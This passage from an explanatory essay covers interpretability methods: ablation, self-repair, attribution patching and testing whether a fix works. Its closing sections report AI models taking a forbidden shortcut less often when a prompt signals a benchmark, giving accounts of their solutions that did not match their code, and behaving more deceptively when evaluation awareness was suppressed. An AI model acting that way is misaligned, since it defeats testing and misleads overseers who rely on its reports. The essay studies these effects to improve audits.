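| A and its backup | −2.5 | −1 |

An analyst ablates component A, sees no change because a backup compensates, and rules A out. The analyst then ablates component B, which stops the behavior on every prompt in the audit, and reports a fix, although the behavior continues on other prompts. Ablating both A and its backup would have stopped the behavior on both sets of prompts.

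Wrongly declaring the behavior gone is usually a worse mistake than wrongly dismissing A, because the analyst stops looking once the audit is recorded as a fix. An analyst who has dismissed A still has a misbehaving model and keeps looking for the cause.

### Why ablation rankings often survive

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of how much a component matters, but they defend it for the more limited purpose of mapping circuits, which only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if later components make up for much of the loss.

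Suppose one head has a direct effect of 4 on a logit and another has a direct effect of 0.5. If later components restore 70% of the first head's effect and none of the second's, ablating the first head still lowers the logit by 1.2, while ablating the second lowers it by 0.5. Ablating the second head would have the larger effect only if later components restored more than 87.5% of the first head's effect.

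Engineers have another reason to trust ablation. It measures how the model behaves with a component removed, which is what matters for a fix. A direct effect describes a model whose other components don't respond to the removal, and nobody will use that model.

The argument for trusting ablation rankings depends on self-repair being partial. Rushing and Nanda note that repair can be complete or excessive on some narrow sets of prompts, and audits often use narrow sets. For example, in the three smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues tested, ablation alone would have made the heads that supply the right name look slightly harmful.

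Components near the cutoff can also be misjudged, because the amount of repair varies between them. If an analyst keeps every head whose ablation lowers the logit by at least 0.3, a head with a direct effect of 0.6 is kept when later components restore 40% of that effect but excluded when they restore 60%.

Even a perfect ranking of the parts by importance would not show that a fix works, because the engineer needs to know how much of the behavior remains after the most important parts are removed.

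### Finding what single ablations miss

An analyst can test whether later components are hiding a part's contribution by holding their outputs fixed during the ablation. This takes three runs on the same prompt. The analyst first runs the model normally and saves each later component's output, then ablates the part and records the result. In the third run, the analyst ablates the part again but restores the saved outputs of the suspected components. If the unwanted logit falls further in the third run than in the second, those components were compensating. In the example above, ablating head A leaves the unwanted token 0.5 ahead on the audit's prompts, but ablating A while holding its backup at its normal output of zero puts the token 2.5 behind.

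The result depends on which components stay frozen. Freezing all of them gives the ablated part's direct effect. Freezing only the normalizing factors removes compensation from rescaling, and Rushing and Nanda recommend this to keep the model closer to its ordinary state. They also suggest path patching, in which the analyst replaces a part's output only in the input to particular later components. Freezing components suspected of compensating one at a time can miss compensation, as it did in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, where several heads made up for one another.

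Freezing is a diagnostic method that would be hard to deploy as a fix. The saved outputs come from a normal run of the same prompt, so they may still carry information that the ablated part supplied. Mixing saved and recomputed outputs may also put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Co-ablation is more useful for the fix itself, because the engineer can keep the whole set of parts switched off. After ablating a part, the engineer searches the model again, ablates whatever now matters to the behavior, and repeats this until the behavior stops or useful abilities start to degrade. It is essential to compare the result with ablating random sets of the same size, because removing enough of a model will suppress almost any behavior. To choose candidates, the engineer can use conditional co-ablation, which ranks parts by how much more they matter once a known part is gone. In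 11 of 12 held-out cases covering four kinds of mechanism, Gong and colleagues found that higher-scoring parts tended to account for more of the model's self-repair, which they measured with separate interventions.

A search that finds no more backups does not prove that none exist. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so nobody can test every combination. The search also needs a correct starting point, which an analyst lacks after dismissing the main part.

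### Searching with gradients

Even testing parts singly can be too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that an analyst could ablate on one prompt of 1,024 tokens in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Each ablation would take a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients:

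estimated effect = (replacement output − normal output) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the behavior's score changes as the part's output begins to change, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant. Analysts then ablate the parts with the highest estimates, which reveals any that were overrated. Important parts that the estimate ranks too low never get this check.

Kramár and colleagues identify two common reasons for such misses. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A small change to the head's input then hardly changes its attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the input entirely might shift the attention to another token. They correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

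The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel, as they do in self-repair. Suppose ablating a head directly lowers a logit by 4 and later components restore 3.6, for a true effect of −0.4. If the gradient overstates the response of the later components by 10%, the estimate becomes −4 + 3.96 = −0.04, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They then sum the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and all the compensation comes from one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect, which has a size of 4. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.04 as before. The corrected estimate is (4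 + 0 + 8 × 0.04)/9 = 0.48, close to the true size of 0.4.

Together, the two corrections form the method AtP*. Its developers also ablate random subsets of the parts that it ranks low, which gives a statistical bound on the effects it may still have missed. The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is mixed. The developers highlight three parts whose ranking improved greatly once they blocked gradients layer by layer. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

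Suppose later components restore the whole 4 instead of 3.6. The corrected estimate is 4/9, or 0.44, so the method flags the head as a candidate. But ablating the head alone has no net effect, so the analyst discards it as a false alarm. Before discarding a part like this, the analyst should freeze the later components or ablate it together with possible backups.

Gradient estimates can also help find the backups. On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues found that AtP*'s layer-blocking estimate, applied to the intact model, ranked a documented backup above another head only 66.5% of the time. When they computed the estimate before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the change, the figure rose to 93.8%, almost the same as for their full ablation method. Comparing the two states mattered much more than whether they used gradients or real ablations.

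*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature, the change in the gradient as the part's output moves toward its replacement. To save computing time, the method corrects only the estimates that look unreliable. Correcting the estimates for 19.0% of the parts in Gemma-2-2B reduced the median error by 30.1%, and correcting 7.0% in Pythia-410M reduced it by 10.1%. Better estimates of single effects still don't reveal a part whose removal has an effect only when something else is also missing.

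### Checking what caused the drop

When an ablation does reduce a behavior, the replacement value may be responsible. In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, for example, a researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 and found a feature that is active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find the head that drives this feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time, first replacing each head's output with zero and then with its average. The table shows how the feature's activity changed.

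| Head ablated | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to be the main source of the feature, but under mean ablation no head in the layer appears to be. This may be because the feature depends on the head's usual output rather than on anything specific to the prompt, or because an output of exactly zero, which never occurred in training, disrupts later computation. Mean ablation doesn't rule out backups, so the heads may still matter jointly. The experiment covers one layer of one model and did not include resample ablation, so it shows only that the discrepancy can be this large.

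An engineer who plans to zero head 3 permanently can rely on the 57% figure, because it measures the effect of zeroing that head. It doesn't show that the head detects repetition, or that disabling the head another way would work as well.

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the part had worked out about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may carry false information about the prompt or clash with what the rest of the model has computed. To reduce spoofing, they replace the part's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

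a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(prediction with the part held at a, normal prediction)

L measures how far apart the two predictions are. Nobody can write down a* directly, so the researchers start from the part's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant, a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best match a*. Resampling picks a different value each time, but each value does at least as much average damage as a*, so resampling does too. Because a* also contains no information about the prompt, any extra damage from one of the usual methods comes from spoofing.

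On the indirect-object task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson also compared each method's ranking of the heads and layers with the ranking obtained with carefully matched prompts that contain different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

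Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with a constant, is a demanding test of whether that component causes a behavior. If an analyst computes the constant on prompts that trigger the behavior, it preserves the model's predictions on those prompts, including the unwanted ones, as well as any constant can. If the behavior still disappears, the component was probably supplying information that the behavior depended on. If the behavior survives, the component may be irrelevant, or backups may have replaced it. Later components can still respond while the analyst searches for the constant, so the analyst may even end up with a value that makes the most of their compensation.

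Testing a single replacement value also shows the behavior at only one level of activity. The analyst can clamp the part at several values, such as 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal activity and then a few negative values, and record the behavior at each. If the behavior changes only at values the part never reaches by itself, the clamp is probably adding a new signal rather than removing an old one. If the behavior becomes rarer whether the clamp raises or lowers the part's activity, refusals or general disruption may be the reason, as with the credential searches in Claude Mythos Preview. An abrupt change is harder to interpret, because a backup may have switched on or off, or the unwanted token may have been only slightly ahead of another token and fallen behind it. The analyst should therefore record logits along with behavior.

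The curve can also show how much of a behavior comes from other sources. In the true-or-false experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, setting Llama 3 8B's main neuron to its value on the opposite statement lowered the model's margin in favor of the right answer from 7.78 to 3.67. The model still favored the right answer, even though this change went well past removing the neuron's signal.

### Testing the behavior itself

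An engineer who clamps a feature at zero has to judge the fix by the model's behavior on prompts they did not use to find the feature, set the clamp or decide when to stop adjusting it. The feature's inactivity isn't evidence that the fix works, because the clamp guarantees it. The new prompts should differ from the originals in format and subject as well as wording. A retest with new sentences in the old format would have missed some of the failures in the bias and fact-editing experiments.

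Suppose an engineer runs 300 fresh trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At 95% confidence, the engineer can rule out failure rates above about 1% but not rates below that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still allowed | Failures per million uses at that rate |
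|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A test with no failures is also weak evidence if the behavior was rare to begin with. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time will have no failures in 300 trials about 5% of the time, even without a fix, so the engineer should run the original model on the same prompts. Trying many versions of a fix makes a lucky result more likely. If an engineer tests 20 clamps on 300 trials each and none changes a 1% failure rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one will show no failures.

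The trials must be independent, too. If the 300 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and whether the model misbehaves depends on the scenario, the engineer effectively has only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

Long tasks need their own tests, because each step is another chance to fail. At a failure rate of 0.1% per step, a 50-step task has about a 5% chance of failing at least once. The model's earlier output also becomes part of its input, which can bring back a behavior that the clamp suppressed at first.

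Running more trials doesn't show how a fix will perform on inputs unlike those tested, and even a slight difference in the input can matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are quick and tentative, and neither model was ablated. But an engineer who tests a fix on Fable 5.2 with prompts that look like a benchmark could credit the fix with an improvement that comes from the prompts.

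Scoring can fail in a similar way. On a wider set of environments, peralice at first suspected that the automatic grader had wrongly flagged some of the model's runs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. Peralice then found that the numbers in the descriptions didn't match those in the code. A test of behavior should therefore check what the model did as well as what it reported.

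Fixes made by retraining a model instead of ablating a part also need such tests. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training directly on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

### Feature suppression in laboratory audits

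AI companies also suppress features when testing models. If a model detects that it is being tested, its good behavior in the test may not carry over to real use. Researchers can try to suppress this detection, called evaluation awareness, and see whether the model behaves worse.

Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and described the results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its report on the model's safety tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations became active more often over the course of post-training, and the researchers steered against them. They also steered along directions derived from contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario fictional and another calling it real. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that with this steering the model mentioned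 being in a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

The increase in misbehavior suggests that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test. This evidence would be stronger if steering equally hard against unrelated features did not produce the same increase, since any strong steering can disturb a model's judgment.

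The reassuring part of the result is harder to rely on because it assumes that steering stopped the model from recognizing the test. The researchers observed only that the model's outputs mentioned being in a test less often. Other features may represent the same information, or later layers may recompute it from the prompt. In either case, that information could still be causing the model's good behavior. To reduce this doubt, researchers could look for signs of recognition in later layers while the features are suppressed, try several steering strengths, and repeat the experiment with features from a separately trained autoencoder.

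Anthropic has continued to use the method, and its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness. A 2026 card from the company includes a Mythos model's review of the card's alignment section. According to the review, one of the issues that received the most attention inside the company was a finding that suppressing these representations increased deceptive behavior more than it had in recent earlier models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behavior.

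Detecting that a model recognizes an evaluation doesn't show how that recognition affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For the card, an AI judge decided whether signs of awareness inside the model were connected to one of its choices. The judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Linking internal activity to a choice is the first step in the argument from ablation to fix, and the next step would require an intervention.

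These questions matter because companies base claims about catastrophic risk on such audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly on the basis of the alignment assessment, that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The evaluation organization METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.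 Their review was fairly brief, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and assessed the argument as a whole rather than feature suppression in particular. But if limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low, we will need better evidence about how more capable models behave, including evidence that a model could not produce the behavior without the suppressed feature.
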